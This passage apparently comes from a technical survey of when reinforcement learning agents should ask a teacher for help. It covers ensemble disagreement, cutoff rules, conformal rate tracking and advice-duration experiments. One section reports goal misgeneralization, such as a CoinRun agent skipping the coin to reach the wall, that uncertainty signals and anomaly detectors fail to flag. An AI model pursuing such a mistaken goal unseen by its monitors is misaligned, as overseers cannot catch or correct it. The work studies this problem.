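Even when disagreement rises after a change, it may not identify the states with the largest errors. In *Perturb and Correct*, the rank correlation between variance and squared error on the four-legged robot fell from 0.32 on familiar data to 0.09 on the data furthest from training. With a correlation of 0.09, an agent that asked for advice in the most uncertain tenth of states would ask in only about 13% of the tenth with the largest errors. In another test, the correlation was slightly negative under a moderate change, while in a third it rose from 0.60 to 0.85. How well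 disagreement ranks errors in training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will rank them after a change.

### When every member has learned the wrong goal

Some failures produce no disagreement among ensemble members. Trinh and colleagues trained an agent on CoinRun levels where the coin was always against the wall at the far right, then tested it on levels where the coin could be anywhere. The agent often jumped over a coin in the middle of the level and continued to the wall.

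During training, reaching the coin and reaching the wall earned the same reward at the same moment. A value function for one goal can therefore match a value function for the other in every training state, so the training loss can't distinguish them. Neither masks nor separate targets help, because every subset of the data fits both goals equally well and the rewards in the targets are the same. Prior functions might make members differ when the coin is in a new place, but only if moving a few pixels changes the random networks' output enough.

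Disagreement can still reveal the problem if some members learn one goal and some the other. Suppose each network independently has a 95% chance of learning to run to the wall. All members would then learn the wall goal 77% of the time in an ensemble of five, but only 36% of the time in an ensemble of 20. A larger ensemble is therefore more likely to include a member that learned the other goal, but that one member raises the variance less. If one member estimates the value of running past the coin at 4 and the rest estimate it at 9, the variance is 4 with five members and about 1.2 with 20.

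Similar problems occur outside CoinRun. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) describes an agent trained to visit a series of locations in the right order, sometimes alongside a partner that already knew the order. The agent learned to follow the partner, but in one test a new partner visited the locations in the worst possible order. The members of an ensemble trained in the original setting could agree that following is best, since following had always led to reward. The agent did observe its most recent reward, so a run of penalties might eventually look unfamiliar and raise disagreement, but only after the agent had made the mistakes.

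Trinh and colleagues found that kind of delay with other signals, though they did not test ensembles. Five of their rules used a single agent's probabilities for its actions. Depending on the rule, the agent asked for help when the highest probability was low, when the probability of the action it had picked was low, when the raw network output corresponding to one of those probabilities was low, or when the entropy of the whole distribution was high. The helper was another agent, trained on levels with the coin in random positions. All five rules improved on acting alone, but the agent rarely asked when it encountered the coin. It asked mostly when it reached the right-hand wall, after it had already made the mistake that the help was meant to prevent.

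They also tested Deep SVDD, a method that learns a compact region around the training data and treats anything outside it as an anomaly. One version received the game image and the other received the agent's internal features. Neither did better than asking for advice at random times.

To find out why, Trinh and colleagues trained two more networks to decide when to ask, this time directly on the test levels. The network that received the game image asked on 11.4% of steps when the coin was present and never when it was absent. The network that received only the agent's features asked on 6.1% of steps with the coin and 13.4% without it. It had learned to ask near ledges, where coins often happened to be. They conclude that the agent's features did not represent the coin. If so, several value heads using those features would have agreed wherever the coin was. Separate networks might have represented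 the coin differently, but the experiment did not include any.

Danesh, Trinh and colleagues (2025) made a much broader comparison in *Learning to Coordinate with Experts*. Their benchmark covers 19 environments from gridworlds, video games and simulated robot manipulation. An agent that has mastered its training tasks faces harder or altered ones, and at each step decides whether to act or hand control to an expert it had no access to during training.

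The signals again came from single agents, and none of the methods described used an ensemble. Danesh and colleagues tested the highest action probability, the gap between the two highest probabilities, the entropy, two measures based on the network's raw outputs, Deep SVDD, and asking at random. No method came first in more than 3 of the 19 environments, and asking at random did surprisingly well.

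Danesh and colleagues estimated an upper bound by training networks to decide when to hand over control, with access to the expert and the test tasks. In 15 environments, these networks did better with the raw observation than with only the agent's internal features or action probabilities. Danesh and colleagues take this to suggest that an agent trained only to act alone does not acquire easily extracted uncertainty information. This is also a reason for caution about ensemble disagreement. However, an ensemble compares several networks trained from different starting points, and the benchmark has not tested whether that comparison supplies the missing information.

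Danesh and colleagues also propose a way to test, before deployment, a rule for when an agent should ask for help. They train a weaker agent on only a few of the training tasks, let it ask the finished agent for help on the rest, and choose the rule that works best. In most environments, choosing under the real test conditions instead would have improved the choice only slightly. A designer could use the same method to check whether an ensemble's disagreement predicts failure. But it would not reveal a wrong goal like the one in CoinRun. If the coin is against the wall in every training level, the weak agent and its helper can both run to the wall and appear to succeed.

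### What a guarantee would need

Mathematical guarantees exist for agents that ask when plausible models disagree. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) studies a program that learns to imitate a demonstrator and can hand any decision back to the demonstrator. The program starts with a finite or countably infinite list of policies the demonstrator might be following, each with a prior weight. Whenever the demonstrator acts, the program updates the weights by Bayes' rule, which raises the weights of policies that predicted the action well.

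At each step the imitator considers only the leading policies. A policy qualifies if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all policies ranked above it. Suppose three policies have weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and α is 0.2. The second qualifies because 0.3 exceeds 0.2 × 0.9, but the third does not, because 0.1 is less than 0.2 × 1. The imitator then takes each action with the lowest probability that any qualifying policy gives it, and uses the remaining probability to ask:

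| | Left | Right | Ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| First policy | 0.7 | 0.3 | |
| Second policy | 0.4 | 0.6 | |
| Imitator | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

The guarantee depends on the demonstrator's true policy being on the list and staying among the leaders. If it does, the imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so it never takes an action on its own that the demonstrator would never take. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true policy stays among the leaders throughout with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its prior weight. They also prove that the probability of asking tends to zero over time, and that events very unlikely under the demonstrator remain unlikely under the imitator. The last result requires the environment to respond the same way whoever chooses the action.

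In the demonstration, an imitator gradually takes over from a travel agent who recommends restaurants to three demanding clients. The list contains about half a million policies, and a client quits if the recommendations clearly stop matching their tastes. Over 20 runs, the imitator asked an average of about 487 times per run, or for about 4% of the roughly 12,300 recommendations, and no client quit.

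The proven limit on asking is far looser than this. The theorem bounds the sum of the cubed probabilities of asking by

|A| α⁻³ (24/*w* + 12),

where |A| is the number of actions. With the demonstration's α of 10⁻¹⁴ and equal prior weights, that comes to about 2 × 10⁵⁰. The theorem ensures that asking eventually becomes rare, but here it gives no useful estimate of how soon.

Cohen and colleagues say that requiring the true policy to be on the list is a main weakness and is unrealistic in many settings. An ordinary value ensemble is much further from meeting this condition. The network design may be able to represent the correct values, but the ensemble contains only the few solutions that training found. If all five members run to the wall, the correct goal is not among the models the agent compares. RCMP also averages differences, whereas the imitator takes a minimum, so one correct member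 might not be enough to trigger a request. RCMP's agent also does not use the teacher's answers to reweight its members.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) sets out what an agent needs if a single mistake can be irreparable. In its model, each step has some probability of avoiding catastrophe, and the agent tries to maximize the product of these probabilities. Even a 99.9% chance at every step leaves only a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 steps. The agent can learn only by asking a mentor, and the share of steps on which it asks has to shrink towards zero.

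An agent that rarely asks for advice provably cannot, in general, be relied on to avoid catastrophe. The proof divides the possible situations into many small sections, each with its own safe action, so asking in one section gives no information about the next. An agent that asks too rarely must guess in most sections, and over a long enough period it is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

Two assumptions make the guarantee possible. The first, local generalization, is that using the mentor's action from a similar situation loses at most a constant *L* times the distance between the two situations. The second is that the mentor's policy belongs to a known class that is simple enough to learn. For some classes, the situations must also not be too concentrated in a few places. The agent keeps weights on candidate policies and sometimes asks at random to update them. Its other requests are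 based on distance rather than disagreement, and it makes them whenever the current situation is too far from every earlier one in which the mentor took the action the agent now intends to take.

Under these assumptions, the rate of asking and the gap between the agent's performance and the mentor's both approach zero. But if *n* numbers describe each situation, the bound on requests over *T* steps grows as *T* to the power (4*n* + 1)/(4*n* + 2), ignoring constants and logarithms. For a million steps, that factor is 100,000 if *n* is 1 and about 720,000 if *n* is 10. For an agent that sees thousands of pixels, the bound allows requests at nearly every step.

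*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward. The agent never restarts, may face an endless variety of states and can make errors that it can't undo. Under similar assumptions, its average reward approaches the mentor's while its requests for help become rare. Unlike Cohen and colleagues' method, this one doesn't require computing Bayesian weights over models, but it still assumes that nearby states require similar actions.

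CoinRun shows how demanding that requirement is. Moving the coin changes only a few pixels, so the new level is close to a familiar one in pixel distance, but the familiar action now misses the coin. The assumption can still hold with a very large *L*, but the guarantee is then proportionally weaker. A distance measured in features that represent the coin would avoid the need for such a large *L*, but the agent that Trinh and colleagues trained had no such features.

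## From a fixed cutoff to a sliding window

Even when disagreement ranks states correctly, an agent needs a cutoff above which it asks for advice. RCMP used constant cutoffs of 0.11 and 0.1. A constant is hard to choose because the scale of disagreement is unknown before training starts and differs widely between tasks, as Nuttall's cutoffs showed. The scale also changes during training, falling from the start on some tasks and rising at first on others.

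*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* explains that the agent misses useful advice early in training if the cutoff is too high, and comes to rely on the teacher if it is too low. Adjusting the cutoff by a fixed factor during training doesn't solve the problem, according to *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration*, because a good factor also differs between tasks.

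### Cutoffs fitted to past mistakes

Chernova and Veloso (2009) faced the same problem in *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy*, where agents learn only by copying a teacher's demonstrations. For each state, a classifier outputs an action and a confidence score. The agent asks for a demonstration when the score is too low.

A single cutoff can fail in at least three ways. In one example, the classifier separates two actions perfectly, but the cutoff is so strict that the agent would still ask for advice on 28% of the points. In another, the demonstrations of two actions overlap, and a lenient cutoff lets the agent act alone where it can't tell them apart. In the third, the examples of the two actions have very different distributions, so a cutoff that suits one action marks 42% of the other's points as uncertain.

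Their remedy is to set a separate cutoff for each decision boundary, or for each cluster if the classifier represents an action by several clusters of examples. The agent trains on part of the demonstrations and classifies the rest. Each cutoff is the agent's average confidence in the mistakes it made for that boundary or cluster. If three mistakes in a cluster had confidences of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, the agent would ask whenever its confidence in that cluster was 0.6 or lower. Where it made no mistakes, the cutoff is zero and low confidence never triggers a request.

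A second test handles unfamiliar states, because a classifier can be highly confident in a region with no data, even when data surround it. The agent also asks for advice when its distance to the nearest demonstration is more than three times the typical distance between a demonstration and its nearest neighbour. This cutoff adapts to the scale of the data too.

On a simulated highway, an agent with the best hand-picked single cutoff needed 1,008 demonstrations before it stopped asking, while one with separate cutoffs needed 504. The second agent also spent less time in collisions (1.9% of steps against 3.8%). Its classifier had between 9 and 41 clusters during training, too many to tune by hand. The evidence comes from one simulated task. Unlike later methods, this one bases its cutoffs on the agent's mistakes, so an agent that stops making them also stops asking. A reinforcement learning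 agent can't copy the method directly, because it has no set of correct value estimates to test itself against.

### The window algorithm

*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* instead has the agent compare each disagreement value with its own recent ones. The sliding window stores up to *N* values in two forms: a queue, which keeps them in order of arrival, and a balanced search tree, which keeps them in order of size. At each step, the agent does the following:

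1. It computes the disagreement for the current state.
2. It multiplies the number of stored values by a chosen proportion and looks up the value at that position in the tree. This is the cutoff.
3. It asks for advice if the current disagreement is strictly greater than the cutoff.
4. If the window is full, it deletes the oldest value from the queue and the tree.
5. It adds the current value to both.

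The queue identifies the value to delete, and the tree gives the cutoff without sorting the whole window again. The work per step grows only with the logarithm of *N*. For 10,000 values, finding a place in the tree takes about 13 comparisons, which is negligible compared with running a neural network. The current value enters the window only after the decision, so it doesn't influence its own cutoff.

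*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* describes the proportion in two ways, so anyone implementing the method has to choose between them. In the first, the agent asks when the current value exceeds that proportion of recent values, so a setting of 0.1 would make it ask on about nine steps in ten. In the second, the agent asks when less than that proportion of recent values are higher than the current one, so the same setting would make it ask on about one step in ten. The second reading fits the aim of asking only at critical moments.

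The tests covered proportions of 0.05, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 on four control tasks, with 20 runs each. On Acrobot, Mountain Car and Lunar Lander, the best setting was always 0.1 or 0.3. On Cart-Pole, it was 0.05 for one type of network and 0.5 for the other, but the choice mattered least there. Most settings performed similarly, and the paper recommends a value between 0.1 and 0.3.

Small advice budgets may explain part of this insensitivity. On Acrobot, the agent could receive 100 steps of advice in 200,000 steps of training. If it asked on 5% of steps, it would use up the budget within 2,000 steps. At that rate, the Mountain Car budget of 500 would last at most 10,000 of 500,000 steps. Each request brought up to five consecutive steps of advice, so the budgets probably ran out sooner. The settings therefore differed mainly in how they spread the advice over the first 1% or 2% of training, unless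 disagreement was falling fast enough to limit requests.

### A window of ten values

Suppose the window holds the values 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04, 0.05, 0.05, 0.06, 0.08, 0.10 and 0.20, and the agent asks for advice when the current disagreement is above the eighth-smallest value, 0.08. It would ask in a state with a disagreement of 0.09 but not in one with 0.07. With a fixed cutoff of 0.1, it would ask in neither.

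If all the values halve, the eighth-smallest becomes 0.04 and the two new states have disagreements of 0.045 and 0.035, so the agent still asks in the first and not in the second. An agent with a fixed cutoff of 0.1 stops asking, because even the largest value in the window has dropped from 0.20 to 0.10, which is not above the cutoff.

The window uses only the order of the disagreement values, so the agent asks in the same states whether its designer measures disagreement by the variance or the standard deviation, divides by the number of ensemble members or by one less, or multiplies every reward by ten. For the variance, this removes the scale problems that make published cutoffs hard to reuse.

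The Jensen-Shannon divergence is an exception, because rescaling the rewards can change how states rank. Suppose two heads both prefer the first of two actions in one state, by margins of 5 and 1. In another state, one head prefers the first action by 0.5 and the other prefers the second by 0.5. The divergences are 0.090 and 0.030, so the first state ranks higher. If all rewards are ten times larger, the divergences are about 0.00002 and 0.65, and the second state ranks higher.

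A long run of high readings exposes a more serious weakness. Suppose the ten original values arrived in the order given, and the agent then enters an unfamiliar region where every state has a disagreement of 0.5:

| Reading of 0.5 | Cutoff | Does the agent ask? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.08 | Yes |
| Second | 0.10 | Yes |
| Third | 0.20 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.50 | No |

Each reading enters the window and pushes out an old, low one. After three readings, the eighth-smallest value is 0.5, so the fourth reading is not above it and the agent stops asking. Its disagreement has not fallen, and it may have learned nothing, because three steps are rarely enough for new experience in the replay memory to affect the estimates.

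If the cutoff is the *k*th-smallest of *N* values, the agent makes *N* − *k* + 1 requests in such a region before it stops. Once high readings fill the window, the cutoff comes down only after *k* low readings. In the example, the agent would not ask for advice at a disagreement of 0.3 until it had spent eight steps back in familiar states.

### How the percentile sets the request rate

Real readings vary, so an agent in a long unfamiliar stretch usually doesn't stop asking altogether. Its request rate returns to a level that depends only on the percentile. Suppose the disagreement values all come from the same distribution, their order carries no information, and no two are equal. The current value is then equally likely to take any of the *N* + 1 places in a ranking of itself and the *N* stored values. The agent asks if at least *k* stored values are smaller, which is true for *N* + 1 −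 *k* of those places. The probability of a request is therefore

(*N* + 1 − *k*)/(*N* + 1).

For the window of ten, this is 3/11, or 27%. For a window of 200 values and the 70th percentile (*k* = 140), it is 61/201, or 30.3%, and it approaches 30% as the window grows.

Once disagreement has settled, the agent asks on about 30% of steps, whether disagreement is low because the members have all learned the correct values or high because the agent doesn't know what to do. This is because the formula includes neither the size of the disagreement nor the agent's skill. RCMP's gridworld agent eventually stopped asking under a fixed cutoff, but with a sliding window it would have kept asking in the states with the most disagreement, however small the differences, until its budget ran out.

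The sliding window makes requests depend on how disagreement compares with its recent values. When disagreement falls steadily, each new value is lower than most of those in the window, so the agent rarely asks for advice even if disagreement is still high. When disagreement rises, the agent asks often. This may help explain why Sahir, Das and colleagues (2022), in *Methodical Advice Collection and Reuse in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found that their agents spread requests erratically over training.

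*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* suggests that requests fade naturally as its agent becomes more competent. The percentile rule alone would not produce this, because requests would become less frequent only while disagreement was falling and would return to their usual rate once it levelled off. In the paper's experiments, the advice budget limited how long the agent could keep asking.

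### Window length, start-up and ties

Sahir and colleagues and Wei and colleagues both have the agent ask for advice when its signal exceeds the 70th percentile of the values in a window, but their windows differ greatly in length. Sahir and colleagues store up to 10,000 values of the variance across 100 passes through a second network with dropout. Wei and colleagues store 200 values of the distance between the current state's features and the average features of earlier states, which is a form of novelty. (The printed formula for this distance is a dot product, which is larger for more similar states, so an implementation would have to reverse its sign.) Each group used the same settings for all its tasks.

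A longer window gives a steadier cutoff. If readings are independent and the cutoff is the 70th percentile, the true request rate typically differs from its target by about 3 percentage points with a window of 200 values and 0.5 points with 10,000. Successive states in a game resemble each other, so the rate will vary more than this. A short window can also cover only part of an episode. An agent with a 200-step window would ask for advice in the most uncertain states of an easy passage, even if its ensemble disagreed far more elsewhere in the game.

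A longer window also takes longer to adapt. After entering a region of constant high disagreement, an agent with 200 stored values would ask 61 times before it stopped, and one with 10,000 would ask 3,001 times. After leaving the region, the first agent would need 140 low readings to bring the cutoff down, and the second would need 7,000. The short queue suits Wei and colleagues' method in one respect. On Atari games, they retrain the network that extracts the features every 10,000 steps, which can change all the distances at once, and the queue replaces every old value within 200 steps.

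*Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* argues that window length has little effect because the distribution of uncertainty usually changes smoothly. This is plausible when the agent learns gradually, but less so when it suddenly enters a new part of the task, where it may most need advice.

The agent also needs a rule for the start of training, when the window is empty or nearly empty. With a single stored value, a new reading from the same distribution exceeds it half the time, whatever the percentile. Both groups have the agent ask on every step until the window holds 200 values. Wei and colleagues also favor early advice because it leads the agent to more varied states, whereas an untrained agent acting alone often fails within a few steps and sees only similar ones.

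Sahir and colleagues write that waiting for 200 values has very little impact, since the agent collects them within its first episode. But their agent also takes advice on every step until its network first trains, which requires 10,000 steps in its replay memory. Together, the two rules use about 10,200 requests. That would be about 41% of the 25,000-request budget that Wei and colleagues used for Atari games, so a test of such an agent would partly measure the effect of early advising.

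Ties matter when a score can take only a few values, as vote entropy does in a small ensemble. With five heads and two actions, the possible scores are 0, 0.50 and 0.67. Suppose they make up 60%, 30% and 10% of the window, and the agent should ask on 30% of steps. The cutoff is then the 70th percentile, which is 0.50. An agent that asks only when its score is above the cutoff asks on 10% of steps, and one that also asks when its score equals the cutoff asks on 40%. To reach 30%, it would have to ask at every score of 0.67 and at a random two thirds of the scores of 0.50.

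Letting either of two triggers prompt a request raises the request rate. The agent in *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* keeps one window for epistemic uncertainty and one for aleatoric, and asks for advice if either value exceeds a set percentile of its window. If each trigger fires on 30% of steps, the agent asks on 30% of steps if the triggers always coincide, 51% if they are independent and 60% if they never coincide. To keep the overall rate at 30% with independent triggers, the designer would have to set each cutoff at about the 84th percentile, so that each trigger fires on about 16% of steps.

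### Floors, ceilings and frozen references

The simplest remedy is to limit how far the cutoff can move. With a floor, the agent asks only if disagreement is above both the percentile and a fixed minimum. With a ceiling, it always asks if disagreement is above a fixed maximum. Suppose the window of ten has a floor of 0.01 and a ceiling of 0.3. If all the readings shrink to a hundredth of their size, the largest is 0.002 and the agent doesn't ask. If the readings stay at 0.5 for a long time, it asks at every step until the budget runs out.

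With these limits, the agent never asks when disagreement is below the floor and always asks when it is above the ceiling, as long as budget remains. The limits do not ensure that the agent asks where it is wrong. They also bring back the problem of scale, but less severely, because they only need to be roughly right. A floor that suits one task could still exceed every disagreement value in another.

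The designer can freeze the reference values after training. In one test, *Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* has the trained agent brake to a stop whenever its aleatoric uncertainty exceeds the 90th percentile of values recorded on a validation set. In the densest traffic, this raised the success rate of the agent trained with the CVaR score from 61% to 67%. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the results come from three training runs, with standard deviations of 3 to 5 points. An agent could use the same cutoff to hand control to an expert instead of braking.

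A frozen cutoff doesn't rise during an unfamiliar stretch, so an agent facing a run of 0.5s would keep asking. If deployment resembles validation, the ranking argument also gives the expected request rate. With 1,000 reference values and a cutoff at the 900th, that rate is 101/1,001, or 10.1%. Mistakes won't necessarily cause high readings, though, and an agent that makes no mistakes on familiar tasks would still ask on a tenth of its steps. A frozen cutoff is also unsuitable during training, because the networks keep changing and the stored values soon go out of date.

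Sahir and colleagues propose raising the percentile during training from close to 50 toward 100. If the percentile rose evenly from 50 to 100 and disagreement kept the same distribution, the request rate would fall from 50% to zero and average 25%. A budget of 25,000 would then last exactly 100,000 steps. This avoids endless requests from a skilled agent, but the rate follows a schedule rather than the agent's progress. An agent that learned slowly, or reached a new part of the task late in training, would get little help.

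### Cutoffs fitted to a budget

A designer who knows how much advice is available can calculate which percentile to use as the cutoff. In Mountain Car, the budget is 500 steps of advice in 500,000 training steps, so spreading single-step requests over all of training would require a cutoff at the 99.9th percentile. At the 90th, the budget would last about 5,000 steps. Spreading advice evenly has a drawback, though, because advice is often most useful early on.

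*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses this approach for robots that learn by imitating a human supervisor. The supervisor sets the share of steps on which the robot may request an intervention. The robot computes two scores. The first is the variance of the actions that an ensemble of policies proposes, averaged over the action's components, which resembles RCMP's formula. The second is a risk score, equal to one minus the estimated discounted probability of completing the task. If the share is set to 1%, the cutoff for each score is the 99th percentile of that score over all the states the robot's policy has visited so far.

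The risk score was added because a familiar state can still be difficult. A robot may have seen many examples of threading a ring over a peg, so the policies in its ensemble agree, but a small error at that point makes it fail.

In simulated tests on this task with a target of 1%, high variance triggered a switch to human control on 1.15% of steps and high risk on 0.79%. Hoque and colleagues describe both rates as approximately within the target. But if no switch was counted under both triggers, the total is 1.94%, almost double the target. A supervisor who wants 1% overall would have to divide that 1% between the two triggers.

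After training, the robot that used both scores succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 49 when either score was missing. This suggests that disagreement alone misses some moments when asking for help would be useful. However, the robot with both scores also received about 44 human actions per successful training episode, compared with about 8 for the one that used only disagreement. The extra data may account for part of its advantage.

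Using the whole history instead of a recent window makes the cutoff more stable, and the robot can rescore old states with its latest networks so that all the values are on the same scale. But a limit on requests can still stop a robot from asking for help in an unfamiliar region. With 10,000 earlier states and a target of 1%, a run of equally high readings would trigger about 100 requests before they made up more than 1% of the history. The cutoff would then rise to their level, so the robot would stop asking. The method is designed to meet a target request rate, and Hoque and colleagues do not guarantee that the robot will ask before it fails.

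### Tracking a target rate

Quantile tracking controls the rate without storing any values. Angelopoulos, Candès and Tibshirani (2023), in *Conformal PID Control for Time Series Prediction*, use it to keep a forecast's error margin wide enough to contain the true outcome at a chosen rate. The same update can adjust a cutoff for asking:

*c*ₜ₊₁ = *c*ₜ + η(*a*ₜ − *r*).

Here *c*ₜ is the cutoff at step *t*, *r* is the target request rate, η is the step size, and *a*ₜ is 1 if the agent asked and 0 if it did not. With *r* = 0.2 and η = 0.05, every request raises the cutoff by 0.04 and every step without one lowers it by 0.01.

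Suppose the cutoff is 0.08 when the agent meets the run of 0.5s. It asks on the first 11 steps, which raises the cutoff to 0.52. After three steps without a request, the cutoff falls to 0.49 and the agent asks again. From then on, it asks once every five steps. With the window of ten, it would have stopped after three requests.

The guarantee follows from adding up the updates. Over *T* steps, the total change in the cutoff is η times the difference between the actual number of requests and *rT*. The cutoff can't drift far, because above the highest possible disagreement the agent never asks and the cutoff falls, while below the lowest it always asks and the cutoff rises. The difference therefore stays limited, and its effect on the average rate shrinks as *T* grows. If all the values lie between −*b* and *b* and the cutoff starts at zero, Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the rate differs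 from its target by at most

(*b* + η)/(η*T*).

With *b* = 1 and η = 0.05, this is 0.2 percentage points after 10,000 steps. The values can follow any pattern within the limits, whereas the ranking argument for the window assumes that their distribution stays the same.

*Conformal Policy Learning for Sensorimotor Control Under Distribution Shifts* (2023) gives a bound of the same form for any *W* consecutive steps. For 1,000 steps and the same settings, the bound is 2.1 points. A teacher could use this bound to plan a work shift, knowing that requests will not all arrive in the same hour.

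The step size determines how quickly the cutoff reacts. Angelopoulos and colleagues usually set it to a tenth of the highest recent score, so it scales with the scores. *Efficient conformal prediction intervals for time series* (2026) notes that after an abrupt change, a large step may restore the target rate quickly but then cause oscillation, while a small one can miss the target for a long time. The paper combines several step sizes.

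A guaranteed request rate limits demands on the teacher's time but does not adjust to the agent's competence. With a 20% target, an expert agent and a hopeless one will both ask for advice on 20% of steps in the long run. Tracking requests therefore keeps the agent from ceasing to ask altogether in an unfamiliar region, but it does not let the agent ask more often there for long, and it forces a skilled agent to make needless requests.

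### Using the teacher's answers

A better source of information is how often the teacher's action differs from what the agent would have done. Zhao, Simmons and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Interactive Imitation Learning*, use this to calibrate a robot that learns by imitation. The robot puts a range around each action it proposes. The range grows when the expert's action falls outside it and shrinks when the action falls inside. The robot asks for advice when the range is wider than a fixed cutoff.

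Because the robot sees the expert's action only on some steps, the update includes the probability *p* of seeing it. Written for a single number *q* that sets the width of the range, the update is

*q*ₜ₊₁ = *q*ₜ + (γ/*p*)(*e*ₜ − α)

when the robot sees the expert's action, and *q* stays the same when it does not. Here γ is the step size, *e*ₜ is 1 if the expert's action was outside the range and 0 otherwise, and α is the share of steps on which the designer accepts such misses. With γ = 0.01, α = 0.1 and certain feedback, a miss raises *q* by 0.009 and a hit lowers it by 0.001. If the robot sees only one action in five, both changes are five times as large, which compensates for the missing answers.

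In one simulated task, the robot moved a cup to a goal, and after several episodes the expert began to prefer a different goal. The expert had been intervening at random on about 20% of steps. After the change, the robot asked for help so often that the expert was involved in about 60% of steps. With an ensemble of three policies, that figure stayed near 30%. The ensemble had trained on demonstrations of the old goal, and the robot's observations didn't show that the goal had changed, so the policies were unlikely to disagree. The two methods performed similarly when the expert kept the same goal or when only the robot's starting position changed.

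Zhao and colleagues state that, in the long run, the expert's action will fall within the range on the intended share of steps. This can hold only on average, because feedback arrives by chance and a robot that happened to receive none would never adjust its range. They also acknowledge that robots work for limited periods, not the long run. The guarantee does not cover how often the robot asks or whether it asks before a mistake. The cutoff for asking is still a constant, which they tuned by hand to 0.06 in simulation and 0.07 on a real robot arm. But it now applies to differences between actions, which a designer can interpret more easily than the variance of value estimates.

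Another limitation is that the width of the range does not depend on the current state. The robot can use it to see that its recent actions have differed from the expert's, but not to predict which state will cause the next difference. Ensemble disagreement could supply that information. If the robot divided each observed difference by its ensemble's disagreement and tracked the result, the range would be wider in states where the members disagreed more, and the expert's answers would set the overall scale. The range would still be too narrow where all the members made the same mistake.

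The method also depends on answers the robot did not ask for. If the range becomes too narrow and the expert never steps in, the robot neither asks nor learns that it is wrong. In the experiments, random interventions on 20% of steps prevented this. An agent whose teacher speaks only when asked could get similar evidence by asking on a random 1% of steps.

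## What happens after the agent asks

Besides asking at the right time, an agent needs a rule for how long to follow the teacher and a way to learn from the result. Agents with the same trigger and teacher can perform very differently depending on these two choices.

### How long the advice lasts

In the gridworld example, the safe detour takes four moves: up, right, right and down. Suppose the agent prefers the straight route past the hole, and the teacher tells it to move up. If the advice lasts one step, the agent's own policy may take it back down. It has wasted two moves and stored only one record of moving up. The target for that record depends on the agent's own estimate for the square above, which may be wrong. If the agent follows the teacher for all four steps, it reaches the goal and earns the +1. Training on those four records pulls the estimate for the last move towards 1, and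 the estimates for the moves before it, working backwards, towards 0.9, 0.81 and 0.729.

*AC-Teach* (Kurenkov, Mandlekar and colleagues, 2019) calls one policy contradictory to another if following the first policy's advice makes the second take longer to reach the goal. Moving up is contradictory here, because the straight route takes two moves from the original square but three from the square above. The agent in *AC-Teach* chooses between its own action and those of several imperfect teachers. To avoid switching back and forth, it follows the same policy until it is confident that a change would improve its return.

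Other methods fix the length in advance. Sahir and colleagues use one step per request, while *Active Deep Q-learning with Demonstration* uses five, or fewer if the episode ends. RCMP's gridworld agent followed the teacher for the rest of the episode. Longer advice uses up the budget faster, so a budget of 500 steps covers 500 one-step requests but only about 100 five-step ones.

In *Newtonian Action Advice* (2018), the agent follows a person's spoken instruction for a set number of steps, so the person does not have to repeat it. But the agent repeats the same action for all of those steps. Four steps of "up" would take the gridworld agent away from the goal, whereas a teacher who chose each move would choose "up" once and then "right".

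Hou, Hindriks and colleagues (2024), in *Give Me an Example Like This*, argue that short interventions are hard on human teachers, who have to stay alert throughout training and may need to see the preceding moments again before they can take over. Their agent instead requests a demonstration of a whole episode, beginning at a starting position from which its own recent attempt produced large prediction errors. On three simulated navigation tasks, it reached expert-level performance over 50% faster than four other methods. Some of those methods also used a different trigger for asking, so the length of the demonstrations may not explain the whole gain. Whole-episode demonstrations also seldom show the agent how to recover from trouble, because a competent teacher rarely gets into it.

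Correcting one step is sometimes enough. *UOPD* (2026) studies agents that complete tasks over several turns. Its method replaces a single student action in which the teacher has low confidence, then returns control to the student. The student then chose better actions and completed more tasks. A single correction can work if the student can already continue well from the new state, which the gridworld agent could not.

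### Advice at simulated intersections

*Uncertainty-Aware and Temporally Regulated Expert Advice in Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* varied how long advice lasted but kept the same trigger and teacher. The agent drove through intersections without traffic lights in CARLA, a driving simulator. Its inputs were a camera image, a laser-scan map marked with its route, and its speed and acceleration. It chose only how hard to accelerate or brake, while a separate controller steered. The teacher was CARLA's rule-based traffic controller, and the agent carried out whichever of its own commands was closest to the teacher's.

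After asking for advice, the agent followed the teacher for a commitment period, then entered a cooldown during which it could not ask again. The commitment period was meant to expose the agent to whole maneuvers, and the cooldown was meant to make it practise alone.

Each version trained with three random seeds, and each trained agent went through three rounds of tests without the teacher, at three intersections it had not met in training. Traffic density is the number of vehicles as a share of the simulator's maximum. These are the success rates for agents with the CVaR score, with standard deviations:

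| Steps of advice / cooldown | Advice budget | Density 0.75 | Density 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No advice | None | 0.670 ± 0.054 | 0.553 ± 0.065 |
| 1 / 1 | 50% | 0.673 ± 0.043 | 0.527 ± 0.056 |
| 5 / 5 | 50% | 0.735 ± 0.048 | 0.607 ± 0.027 |
| 10 / 10 | 50% | 0.696 ± 0.088 | 0.593 ± 0.097 |
| 20 / 10 | 50% | 0.712 ± 0.054 | 0.600 ± 0.033 |
| 10 / 20 | 50% | 0.659 ± 0.073 | 0.534 ± 0.075 |
| 5 / 5 | 25% | 0.694 ± 0.053 | 0.577 ± 0.086 |
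| 5 / 5 | 75% | 0.642 ± 0.038 | 0.471 ± 0.038 |
| 5 / 5, early stop | 50% | 0.714 ± 0.060 | 0.604 ± 0.078 |
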